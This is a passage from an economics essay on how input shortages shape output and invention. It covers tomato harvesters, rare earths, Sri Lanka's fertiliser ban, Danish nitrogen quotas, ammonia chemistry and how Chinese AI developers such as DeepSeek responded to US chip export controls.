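Clemens and colleagues name two main reasons in the working-paper version of the study: farmers adopted technology that needed less labour, and they changed which crops they grew. Tomatoes for canning are the best-known example of the first. In California, machines harvested about 4% of the crop in 1964 and about 95% in 1968. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had been developing the harvester, and a tomato tough enough to survive it, since the 1940s. The loss of the braceros therefore didn't cause the invention of the harvester, but it gave growers a strong reason to buy one.

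A worked example by Acemoglu shows how much machines can hold wages down. Technology shifts tasks from workers to machines, and suppliers offer more advanced machines when labour is scarce. If 49% of the workers leave and the machines don't change, the wage rises by 56%. If the technology responds, the wage rises by only 25%. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe American farms, but Clemens and colleagues propose the same mechanism. It also means that a government can make an input scarce and still fail to help the people who supply it.

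Changing crops lowers labour use only through a composition effect. A farmer who switches from lettuce to wheat needs fewer workers per dollar of output, but picking lettuce still takes as much labour as before.

### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in many products, including strong magnets, catalysts and lasers. In 2010 China produced more than 90% of the world's supply and cut its export quotas by about 40%. Prices outside China rose many times over by mid-2011 and then fell back. China dropped the quotas in 2015, after the World Trade Organization ruled against them.

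Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and Virananda (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured how much each industry depends on rare earths and used a language model to identify related patents. They then compared industries that depend heavily on rare earths with industries that don't. After the restrictions, patenting and exports both grew strongly in the dependent industries outside China.

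From the patents, they also estimated how easily industries can replace rare earths with other inputs, and concluded that the elasticity is below 1, the opposite of the cotton case. When American cotton ran short, inventors worked on a rival material, whereas rare-earth users worked on getting more out of the scarce metals. Both responses fit the formula. The rare-earth case also fits the rule about cost shares, since rare earths are a tiny part of the cost of a car or a wind turbine.

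The growth in exports is surprising because one would expect an industry to shrink when an essential input becomes expensive. Alfaro and colleagues explain it with a model in which invention more than makes up for the shortage. However, demand for electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare-earth magnets, also grew quickly in the 2010s, so some of the patents and exports would have come anyway. Smuggling also eased the shortage. The high prices lasted only about two years, which makes it harder to attribute everything that followed to them.

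China restricted rare earths again in April 2025 by requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Within two months, Ford had stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets. A car maker can't redesign a motor in a few weeks, so the elasticity over that period is close to zero. The cost of the missing part is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

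It is too early to judge whether these restrictions have led to inventions. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so in December 2026 the public record covered only applications filed up to about June 2025. China also announced much wider controls in October 2025 and suspended them a month later. Companies that expect the rules to keep changing may prefer stockpiling, which protects them immediately, to funding research that takes years.

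### What existed before the shortage

The fastest responses in these cases used equipment that people already had. Cotton mills altered their carding machines within the first year or so of the war, while new gin designs took two to three years. Hanlon finds similar delays earlier in cotton's history, including Eli Whitney's gin, which went on sale within two years of his first visit to a southern plantation. Tomato growers replaced hand picking in about four years, but only because researchers had already spent more than a decade developing the harvester.

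These delays were short because a gin is a simple machine and Britain had a large industry that could make one. Textile inventions made up over 11% of British patents between 1855 and 1883. Dobson & Barlow employed 1,600 people in 1860 and already made a full range of textile machinery, so it could move into gins without building a new business. The patent system also helped by giving inventors provisional protection from the day they applied, so they could start selling at once.

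Thomson's *The Continuity of Wartime Innovation* uses patents, government purchases and company records to study how the war affected US invention in firearms, shoe-making machinery and petroleum. Thomson concludes that wartime inventions came from firms, networks and inventors that existed before the war, and that they continued earlier work. These inventions responded to wartime conditions in general, not to the loss of one input, so they are only indirect evidence about scarcity. They suggest that a sudden need mostly speeds up or redirects work that capable people have already begun.

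British inventors also needed an available substitute, and Indian farmers already grew a cotton that mills could spin. Without that supply, a better gin for Indian cotton would have had no market. Rare-earth users had no comparable substitute, so they had to use the metal more efficiently or wait for new mines.

The producers hit by a shortage may not gain the most from the inventions it prompts. After the Suez Canal opened in 1869, more Indian cotton went to mills on the European continent, and British machine makers sold equipment to spinners around the world. Hanlon suggests that producers in Japan, China, continental Europe and India, who depended more on Indian cotton, may have benefited more from the new machines than the British mills whose shortage had prompted them.

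## Which input–output relationships held when the input was cut?

In most of the well-known restrictions, people found a way around the shortage. Oil importers kept growing after 1973, Germany got through a winter without Russian gas, and British machine makers adapted their equipment to Indian cotton. These cases are not a fair sample, because governments tend to repeal restrictions that ruin output. Those restrictions leave short, messy records, while ones that people can live with may produce decades of data.

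Suppose governments cut off an input 40 times, and output holds in half of the cases. If historians write about 16 of the 20 cases where it held and 4 of the 20 where it fell, readers will conclude that output holds 80% of the time. To correct for this, we need to look for cases where output fell, and Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban is one of the clearest.

### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

On 22 April 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced that Sri Lanka would stop importing synthetic fertiliser and pesticides. The ban became law on 6 May and took effect at once. Only eight months earlier, the agriculture minister had planned to increase the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30% over three years (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi et al., 2025, *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*). The government cited kidney disease in farming areas, although studies with control groups had not shown that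 farm chemicals caused it. It was also running out of foreign currency, and fertiliser imports cost about $400 million a year.

*When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026) reports that the country imported more than 95% of its fertiliser and that imports fell by over 99% within four months. On 31 July the government replaced the ban with a licensing requirement, but a policy brief by the research group PRCI reported in August that the government had issued no licences. The government lifted the ban on 24 November, after protests by farmers and pressure from plantation owners. By then the main rice season, which runs from September to March, was well under way.

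The table's estimates of the damage to rice come from Drechsel and colleagues, the 2026 article and an earlier study, *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023). Its tea estimates come from *Historic Government policy errors undermine tea production* in the Daily FT and Ghose's *Leveraging Satellite Data to Understand the Economic Implications*.

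| Measure | Compared with | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rice yield, farmers' own reports | Earlier harvests | 53% |
| Rice yield, official figures | Yields before the ban | 36% |
| Rice yield, satellite estimate | Previous nine years | 32% |
| Rice yield, adjusted for weather | Expected yield in that weather | About 25% |
| Tea output, 2022 | 2021 | 16% |
| Tea yield, satellite estimate, 2022 | Average of 2014–21 | 29% |

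The 25% figure is the best estimate for rice, because some of the raw fall would have happened anyway. The satellite estimate is not fully independent, since its method was trained on official yields. The 25% figure probably still includes damage from the pesticide ban, which began at the same time. In a survey of 483 farmers, about three quarters reported more insects, disease and weeds.

Comparisons within Sri Lanka help separate the effect of fertiliser from that of the wider economic crisis. Sales by exporters of fertiliser-intensive crops fell 35% relative to those of other agricultural exporters over the following year. The tea figures are harder to interpret, partly because Daily FT also blames bad weather and the loss of fertiliser subsidies just as world prices rose. The two tea estimates are consistent only if growers harvested a much larger area in 2022 or the baseline years differ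 a lot, so the satellite figure may be too high.

Lifting the ban did not restore the old yields. Importers lacked the foreign currency to buy fertiliser, and its world price was at a record high. Rice yields were still about 14% below their earlier level in the main season of 2023/24, according to UC Davis.

The ban may still have saved foreign currency. Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2026), in *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs*, estimate that lost exports offset 48% of the $1.25 billion saved on imports, leaving a net saving of about $650 million. They also estimate an average welfare loss equal to 7.3% of income, with losses of about 19.5% for farmers and 0.7% for workers who could move to other industries.

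### Was the ban too sudden or too complete?

Many critics blamed the speed of the ban. Thilak Kariyawasam, president of the Lanka Organic Agriculture Movement, said soil needs two or three seasons to develop the microbes that organic farming relies on. Most farmers who began making compost could not produce the recommended 5 tonnes per hectare. The government rejected a 99,000-tonne shipment of Chinese seaweed fertiliser over safety concerns.

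Drechsel and colleagues tested whether a slower transition would have worked by adding up the nitrogen in the compost, manure, straw and human waste that Sri Lanka could collect. Their cost figures imply that, under conditions like those of 2021, rice would have been short of about 54,000 of the roughly 65,500 tonnes of nitrogen it required. Several years of investment in collection would have reduced the gap to about 32,000 tonnes. The suddenness of the transition therefore explains about two fifths of the shortfall, and the country's lack of organic material explains the rest.

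This calculation makes a slow transition look easier than it would have been, because it gives all the organic material to rice, leaving none for tea, and assumes crops can use the nitrogen in compost as quickly as the nitrogen in synthetic fertiliser. Filling the remaining gap with imported seaweed fertiliser would have cost about $159 million a year, more than the $114 million that Sri Lanka had been paying for synthetic nitrogen for rice.

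The size of the cut also mattered a great deal. When Ghose and colleagues simulated a 36% cut in the fertiliser supply, rice yields fell by 4.7% and average welfare by only 0.2%. The near-total ban was less than three times as large a cut, but its welfare loss was about 36 times as large. Their model has no time dimension, so it can't show how large the welfare loss from a gradual ban would have been. It does suggest that Sri Lanka could have withstood a partial restriction with little welfare loss, even at short notice.

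The experience also made a gradual change harder. In 2022 researchers found that only 1% of farmers wanted to farm entirely organically, according to Land and Climate Review's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka’s financial crisis?*

### Denmark's nitrogen quotas

Denmark restricted nitrogen slowly and only partly. Nitrate from fertiliser and manure was polluting its groundwater and coastal waters, and in 1987 parliament adopted the first of a series of action plans. Under a 1998 plan, the government capped farmers' nitrogen use at about 10% below the economic optimum, the point beyond which another kilogram of nitrogen costs more than the extra grain is worth. A small cut below the optimum should cost farmers little, because the last few kilograms add grain worth only slightly more than the nitrogen.

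The gap between the quota and the optimum later widened because the government had fixed the national total while higher yields and crop prices raised the optimum (Rolighed, Thorsen and Blicher-Mathiesen, 2023, *Miljøeffekten af den danske undtagelse fra nitratdirektivet*). By 2015 the quota was 18% below the optimum.

Denmark met its first pollution target, set in 1987, without a collapse in farming. Rolighed and colleagues report that nitrate leaching from farmland had fallen 48% by 2003, enough to meet the target. The German Agricultural Society's *N fertiliser application* credits this mainly to strict rules on liquid manure. Farmers had been spreading some of it in seasons when crops could not use it, so they could save nitrogen with little loss of harvest.

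The later quotas did reduce yields and grain protein. After the government loosened them, wheat and barley yields were about 4% higher in 2016–19 than in 2013–15, a slightly larger gain than researchers had expected from field trials. Grain protein rose by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

The protein content of Danish wheat fell from about 11% in the 1990s to 8.4% in 2014, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Quality of Danish grains is at a record low* (2014). Across the border in Schleswig-Holstein, it stayed at about 10.5%. Farmers there used about 220 kg of nitrogen per hectare of wheat, compared with 150 kg in Denmark.

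The quotas did not cause the whole decline. *Analysis of the significant drop in protein content in Danish grain crops* (Styczen, Abrahamsen and colleagues) used about 1,500 field trials to examine how much new crop varieties contributed. A companion study, *Model analysis of the significant drop in protein content*, simulated the crops and soil, and attributed 50% to 70% of the simulated protein drop in winter wheat to the combined effect of fertiliser rules and a fall in nitrogen deposited from the air. The German comparison suggests the rules had a larger share, because new varieties and warmer weather should have affected both sides of the border. However, German farmers may have added nitrogen to compensate.

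Whether output held depends on whether we measure it in grain or protein. From a starting protein content of 8.4%, the changes after the quotas were loosened imply that they had reduced the grain harvest by about 4%, but the protein harvested per hectare by 12% to 14%. Farmers were using 16% to 19% less nitrogen than the optimum, so protein output fell almost as much as the input, while grain output fell much less.

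Protein is about 16% nitrogen, which explains much of this result. If a hectare yields 8 tonnes of grain on both sides of the border, the Danish grain contains about 108 kg of nitrogen and the German grain about 134 kg. German farmers apply 70 kg more, but only about 27 kg of it ends up in the grain. The rest stays in the soil or escapes into air and water. Extra nitrogen is therefore an inefficient way to raise protein, but cutting it still lowers protein.

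Yield statistics leave out the harm done by lower quality. Foreign buyers began asking for shipments without Danish wheat, according to *Danish wheat found wanting by the global market* (Wenande, 2015), which reports complaints from two large grain traders. Farmers also imported extra soya from South America to replace the missing protein in animal feed, according to The Copenhagen Post's *More fertiliser heading to Denmark's fields*. Part of Denmark's nitrogen saving therefore depended on protein grown elsewhere, which resembles leakage. In Farmers Weekly's *Manure-spreading regulation changes cut Danish pig feed bills*, one pig farmer said he could feed 3% less soya after Denmark loosened the rules.

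Estimates of the total cost to farmers range from about 0.5 billion to over 2 billion kroner a year. The higher figure circulated while the government was arguing for looser rules. A later calculation based on actual harvests put the cost at 460 to 900 million kroner.

Finnish farmers' cuts to fertiliser use after the early 1990s offer a partial check. *Reduced fertiliser use and changes in cereal grain weight* found that lower nitrogen use went with lighter grain. Protein fell in 1995–99 but rose again in 2000–05, so lower nitrogen use does not always lead to a lasting decline.

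### After the loosening

Denmark raised the quotas to close two thirds of the gap in 2016 and the rest in 2017. Synthetic nitrogen use rose 15%, from 210,000 tonnes in 2015 to 242,000 in 2016. It fell to 200,000 by 2021, partly because new rules required farmers to make better use of manure.

The government replaced the tight quotas with a requirement for more catch crops, which farmers sow after the harvest to take up leftover nitrogen. Their area grew from about 321,000 hectares in 2014/15 to 505,000 in 2020/21. In a document for parliament (Folketinget, 2016), the government expected nitrogen pollution of some coastal waters to increase temporarily, with the increase peaking at 660 tonnes in 2017. That peak is about 1% of the average yearly load of 57,000 tonnes in 2010–14.

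The nitrogen load in 2020, adjusted for water flow, was 51,000 tonnes, the lowest since monitoring began in 1990. It had reached 66,000 tonnes in 2019, after a drought kept crops from using much of the nitrogen. Rolighed and colleagues note that researchers have changed how they calculate the load, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those for 2010–14. The figures still show that Denmark could allow more fertiliser without an obvious lasting rise in pollution, because it restricted losses in another way.

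### What chemistry fixes

Nearly all synthetic nitrogen fertiliser starts as ammonia, whose molecule has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. A tonne of ammonia must therefore contain about 0.176 tonnes of hydrogen, whatever hydrogen costs. A plant that uses 0.19 tonnes per tonne of ammonia could save about 7% by eliminating waste. After that, a 10% cut in hydrogen cuts ammonia output by 10%.

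Making ammonia also requires a minimum amount of energy, but early plants used far more. Most modern plants get both their hydrogen and their energy from natural gas, which is mainly methane. In the ideal reaction, 7 molecules of methane, with water and air, make 16 molecules of ammonia, which works out to about 21 gigajoules (GJ) of methane energy per tonne of ammonia. The table compares this minimum with rounded figures for the best plants of each period.

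| Best plants | Energy per tonne of ammonia, GJ | Above the floor, GJ |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s, using coke | About 100 | 79 |
| 1950s, using natural gas | About 55 | 34 |
| Late 1970s | About 35 | 14 |
| Since the 1990s | About 28 | 7 |

Energy use fell by about 1.6% a year over the eight decades to the 1990s, but the best plants have barely improved since. The remaining 7 GJ above the theoretical minimum mostly reflects heat losses and the pressure needed to make the reaction run at a useful speed, and each further saving costs more than the last. If the earlier decline had continued, the best plants would have reached the minimum in less than 20 years, so extending the trend beyond that point would have predicted physically impossible energy use.

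The floor also depends on the production method, because the hydrogen in ammonia doesn't have to come from natural gas. Chinese plants get most of theirs from coal, and other plants can get it by splitting water with electricity. However, a plant built for gas can't easily switch.

### Requirements, floors and habits

These cases suggest that a stable ratio of input to output can have three different causes. The input may be part of the product, so each unit of output requires a fixed minimum. Users may consume more than the minimum they need, so they can cut back until they approach it. Or they may use the input out of habit, because it was cheap and their equipment suited it, even though something else could replace it.

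| Input and output | What sets the ratio | Room to save |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen in ammonia | Fixed requirement | Almost none |
| Nitrogen in grain protein | Fixed requirement | Almost none |
| Energy used to make ammonia | Distance from a floor | Large until the 1980s, now small |
| Nitrogen spread per tonne of grain | Distance from a floor | Large at first in Denmark, then at the expense of protein |
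| Natural gas as the source of hydrogen | Habit | Large, but only with new plants |
| Oil in power stations | Habit | Large |

The same input can appear in more than one row, and the answer can change with scale. A German factory often couldn't run without gas, but the country could import what the factory made. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, a single farm could replace synthetic nitrogen with manure and compost, as a few did, but the whole country could not, because all the farms would have needed the same limited supply of organic material. The government treated synthetic fertiliser use as a habit, based on evidence that applied only to individual farms.

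### What people could have known beforehand

Much of Sri Lanka's loss was predictable. Eighteen days after the ban became law, IFPRI's *The ban overkill* (2021) warned that output of all crops would fall. Sri Lankan economists expected potential losses of 33% for rice and 35% for tea, according to a US Department of Agriculture report quoted by S&P Global (2022). The rice forecast was close to the unadjusted fall, and the tea forecast was probably too high.

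Farmers would need about 2.4 tonnes of good compost to replace the 46 kg of nitrogen in 100 kg of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser. Officials could have multiplied this by the rice area and compared the result with the country's compost production. They could also have looked at Bhutan, which had failed to become fully organic in nearly 20 years, even though more than 80% of its farms already used no synthetic chemicals.

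Small trials are a less reliable guide to the effect of a national restriction. Ghose and colleagues estimate that applying field-experiment results to a whole country overstates the damage to yields by 20% to 50%, because wages fall and crop prices rise when everyone loses fertiliser. But small trials don't capture a national shortage of the substitute, which in Sri Lanka pushed the error toward understating the damage.

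Physical requirements are the easiest to know in advance, since a chemist can calculate them without observing a shortage. It is also possible to measure how far users are above the theoretical minimum, by comparing average users with the best ones and the best with that minimum. Habits are harder to recognise because everyone may share them. The most useful evidence is a user elsewhere who already manages without the input, provided there is enough of the substitute for everyone.

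## How have AI developers responded to restricted chips?

An AI model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to text. Developers set these parameters in training, when chips process trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and adjust them to predict the text better. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Compute is the amount of computation used for training, inference and experiments. Developers usually measure it in GPU-hours, each equal to one AI chip working for an hour. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips.

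The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers may have had more chips than the rules suggest, and developers with no shortage also became more efficient. Both points weaken the popular explanation that scarcity forced Chinese developers to become efficient, much as the cotton shortage led British inventors to build better machines for Indian cotton.

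### From slower links to a ban on renting

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the rules several times.

| Date | US rule | Best chip that Nvidia could sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans chips above limits on both computing speed and the speed of links between chips | H800, an H100 with slower links |
| October 2023 | Drops the link limit and counts computing speed | H20, about a seventh as fast as the H100 |
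| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | H20, with a licence |
| January 2026 | Considers applications for the H200 case by case | H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | H200, with a licence |

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the 2023 changes also added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to a BIS list, so factories need a US licence to ship chips to them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

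In early December 2026, US rules allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, but not its newer Blackwell chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including enough supply for American buyers and independent testing in the United States. Chinese importers must also screen their own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

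Few H200s have reached mainland China, partly because the Chinese government restricts imports to reduce dependence on American technology. The US government approved sales to ten companies. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

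On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter. At about $30,000 a chip, that would pay for roughly 80,000 H200s. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips in Hong Kong in other quarters, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the recent loosening of export controls cut the speed gap between unrestricted chips and those available to restricted countries from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. It also finds that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the gap will double in the same time if the limit stays fixed, much as the gap widened under COCOM's limits on computers.

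Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in other countries. A new US rule requires a licence when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

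Congress may tighten chip restrictions further. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026) describes at least four bills, one of which would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects three measures to pass by the end of the year, including one that would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

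### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The best-known evidence for the scarcity claim is DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s using 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

This figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or data. It also assumes that DeepSeek could rent the chips for just two months. Buying 2,048 chips at about $30,000 each would cost roughly $60 million.

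The GPU-hours are more useful than the dollar figure because we can compare them with Meta's. Meta faced no restrictions, and it published similar data for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released five months earlier.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | H800 | H100 |
| Training text, trillion tokens | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Parameters used for each token, billion | 37 | 405 |
| GPU-hours, million | 2.8 | 30.8 |

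The arithmetic needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters used for each. By this measure, Llama needed 11.5 times as much arithmetic as V3, and Meta used about 11 times as many GPU-hours. DeepSeek therefore got about as much arithmetic per hour from an H800 as Meta got from an H100, and nearly all of its saving in GPU-hours came from using fewer parameters per token. The close match between the two ratios also makes it unlikely that DeepSeek understated the compute used in its final run.

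V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Google researchers had trained such a model with over a trillion parameters by 2021, before the controls. Meta chose a simpler design for Llama 3.1 because it was more stable to train, a choice that is easier to make with plenty of chips. Meta switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, although it still had unrestricted access to chips.

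The restriction on the H800 affected V3's design. The H800 could do the arithmetic for AI as fast as the H100, but it exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek cut the model's memory use so that it could avoid tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each calculation across several chips that depends on fast links. In effect, DeepSeek substituted engineers' time for link speed. We can learn little from this case about how developers cope with less computing power, because the H800 had as much computing power as the H100.

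### What each method saves

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V3's successors, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, which keep many of V3's methods and add others. The table shows what each main method saves and whether it existed before October 2022. The latent attention figure comes from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). "Cache" means the stored results for earlier tokens, which take up much of a chip's memory during inference.

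| Method | Saving | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, V4-Pro about 3% | Before the controls |
| 8-bit numbers | Half the memory of 16-bit numbers | Before the controls |
| Multi-token prediction | Produces several tokens per step at inference | Meta researchers, 2024 |
| Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters | Training needs fewer steps | Researchers outside China, 2024 |
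| Latent attention | Up to 93.3% less cache | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Compressed attention | For V4-Pro, 73% less arithmetic per token and 90% less cache than V3.2, with a million tokens of context | DeepSeek, 2025–26 |

Two of the six methods predate the controls, and developers outside China published two more. DeepSeek developed the other two, both attention methods, after the controls began, but they extend ideas that American researchers published in 2019. The savings cannot be multiplied together because they apply to different things, and most of them are in inference rather than training.

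Training has also become more efficient. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, using 13 billion parameters per token. By the same rough measure, this took about 24% less arithmetic than training V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from training V4-Flash on more than twice as many tokens as V3.

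DeepSeek used these gains to train a stronger model, V4-Pro, which took about three times as much training arithmetic as V3. Carmakers similarly used better engines to make cars faster instead of saving petrol.

A change in what developers produce can also lower compute per unit of output. When users send text that a model has already processed, the developer can reuse the cached results. DeepSeek's H800s each handled 9,213 input tokens a second, with 56.3% of them coming from the cache. Excluding those, each chip handled 4,026. If the cached share fell to 20%, the same chip would handle about 5,000. Long, repetitive inputs therefore make a developer look more efficient.

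DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, which has a similar effect. Users can run the models on their own chips, so the companies need less compute for inference, even though each answer takes as much computing as before.

### Chips outside the official count

Developers may also have used more chips than the rules seem to allow, some of them acquired legally. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began, and Chinese companies could buy H800s for a year afterwards.

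Rented chips probably matter more. BIS had long required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies were located, as it reminded exporters in May (BIS, 2026). But a company in Singapore or Malaysia could buy the chips and rent them out. In its November announcement, BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the restrictions on shipments.

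The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). McGuire reports that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips.

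Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. When senators asked Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he did not give a number.

The November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies reported in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This suggests how large the rental market could be. At about $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the lower figure is equivalent to 880,000 chips. Not all of these would have served Chinese companies, but even a tenth is more than 40 times the number of chips in the cluster that trained V3. Technopolis News also says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training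 on banned Blackwell chips, but it doesn't explain what those signs are, so this is weak evidence.

Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but are struggling with training, Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 128 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The run was stable, but it processed at most 0.84 billion tokens, compared with the 32 trillion DeepSeek originally used to train the model.

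DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, expected Huawei to start delivering the training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. This suggests that Huawei's chips contributed little to training DeepSeek's earlier models.

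Finally, a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing. The new model then benefits from compute that another company paid for, and its own GPU-hours don't include that compute. The soya that Danish farmers imported was a similar hidden input.

### Efficiency without a shortage

If scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, their efficiency should have improved faster than that of developers with unrestricted chips. The evidence does not clearly show this, because efficiency was improving quickly everywhere. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen by about 90% between October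 2022 and December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3.

The cost of inference fell even faster. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That period ended before V3 appeared, and the cheapest model at that point came from Google. Better chips and price competition also contributed, so the drop doesn't reflect better methods alone.

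Jin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers did. After October 2022, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards ways to save compute, such as compressing models and making inference more efficient. Chinese developers also responded more strongly to major US policy events. Around these events, the number of copies made of language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones.

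The shift in research fits the theory that inventors try to save a scarce input that is hard to replace. But it is hard to attribute the shift to the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first ones, and many researchers around the world then turned to large language models and the cost of running them. Chinese researchers may have reacted differently to ChatGPT because China had fewer such models at the time. The GitHub result is weaker evidence, because copying a project shows interest in it but doesn't show that anyone saved compute. The difference between the two countries is also only one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks.

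A better test would compare inventions that the shortage should have affected with others, as Hanlon's cotton study did. The H800 offers a natural experiment because the 2022 rules slowed the links between chips without slowing their arithmetic. If scarcity directed invention, Chinese papers from 2023 and 2024 should show an unusual rise in methods that reduce communication between chips, but no similar rise in methods that only reduce arithmetic. V3's memory savings fit this prediction, but they are a single example.

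### Three to six months behind

The best Chinese models are still behind the best American ones. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro trailed the leading models on reasoning tests by about three to six months. On public tests of multi-step tasks that a model carries out alone, V4-Pro matched the other leading open models but did slightly worse than the best closed ones, whose parameters are private. These are the company's own judgements and cover only its own models.

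The estimate of three to six months measures the gap between released models. American developers have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap in what each side can build may be larger. Benchmarks can also understate the gap if developers tune their models to do well on them.

A developer that is slightly behind the leader also needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer that reaches that level three months after the leader needs about 23% less, and one that is six months behind needs about 41% less. Comparing the compute of two equally capable models therefore overstates the skill of the developer whose model came out later. Followers also run fewer failed experiments when they already know that a method works.

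### Closest to Germany in 2022

Of the earlier cases, Germany's winter without Russian gas most resembles the AI case. Germany saved gas but also relied on other sellers and on production abroad. Chinese developers have likewise become more efficient while renting chips abroad and buying the chips the rules allow. Their fastest responses, like those of the cotton mills, mostly adapted existing methods.

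The Soviet case fits less well, although Soviet engineers also copied foreign technology and evaded controls. Soviet computers were years behind, but Chinese models are months behind. Chinese developers can also read most of the world's research on efficient training and use it immediately, while Soviet factories took years to copy a chip.

Germany published how much gas it used, but we have no comparable total for Chinese developers' compute. DeepSeek's GPU-hours cover only one company's final training run. Without the total, we can't work out how much compute Chinese developers use per unit of capability, or say whether the efficient methods or the extra chips did more to keep their models close.

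We also don't know how Chinese developers would respond to a severe shortage. DeepSeek used more training arithmetic for V4-Pro than for V3, which suggests that the controls have so far limited the growth of its compute without reducing it. As the energy calculations showed, a mild cut is weak evidence about a severe one, so we can infer little from four years of partial restriction about what would happen if Chinese developers lost half their compute.

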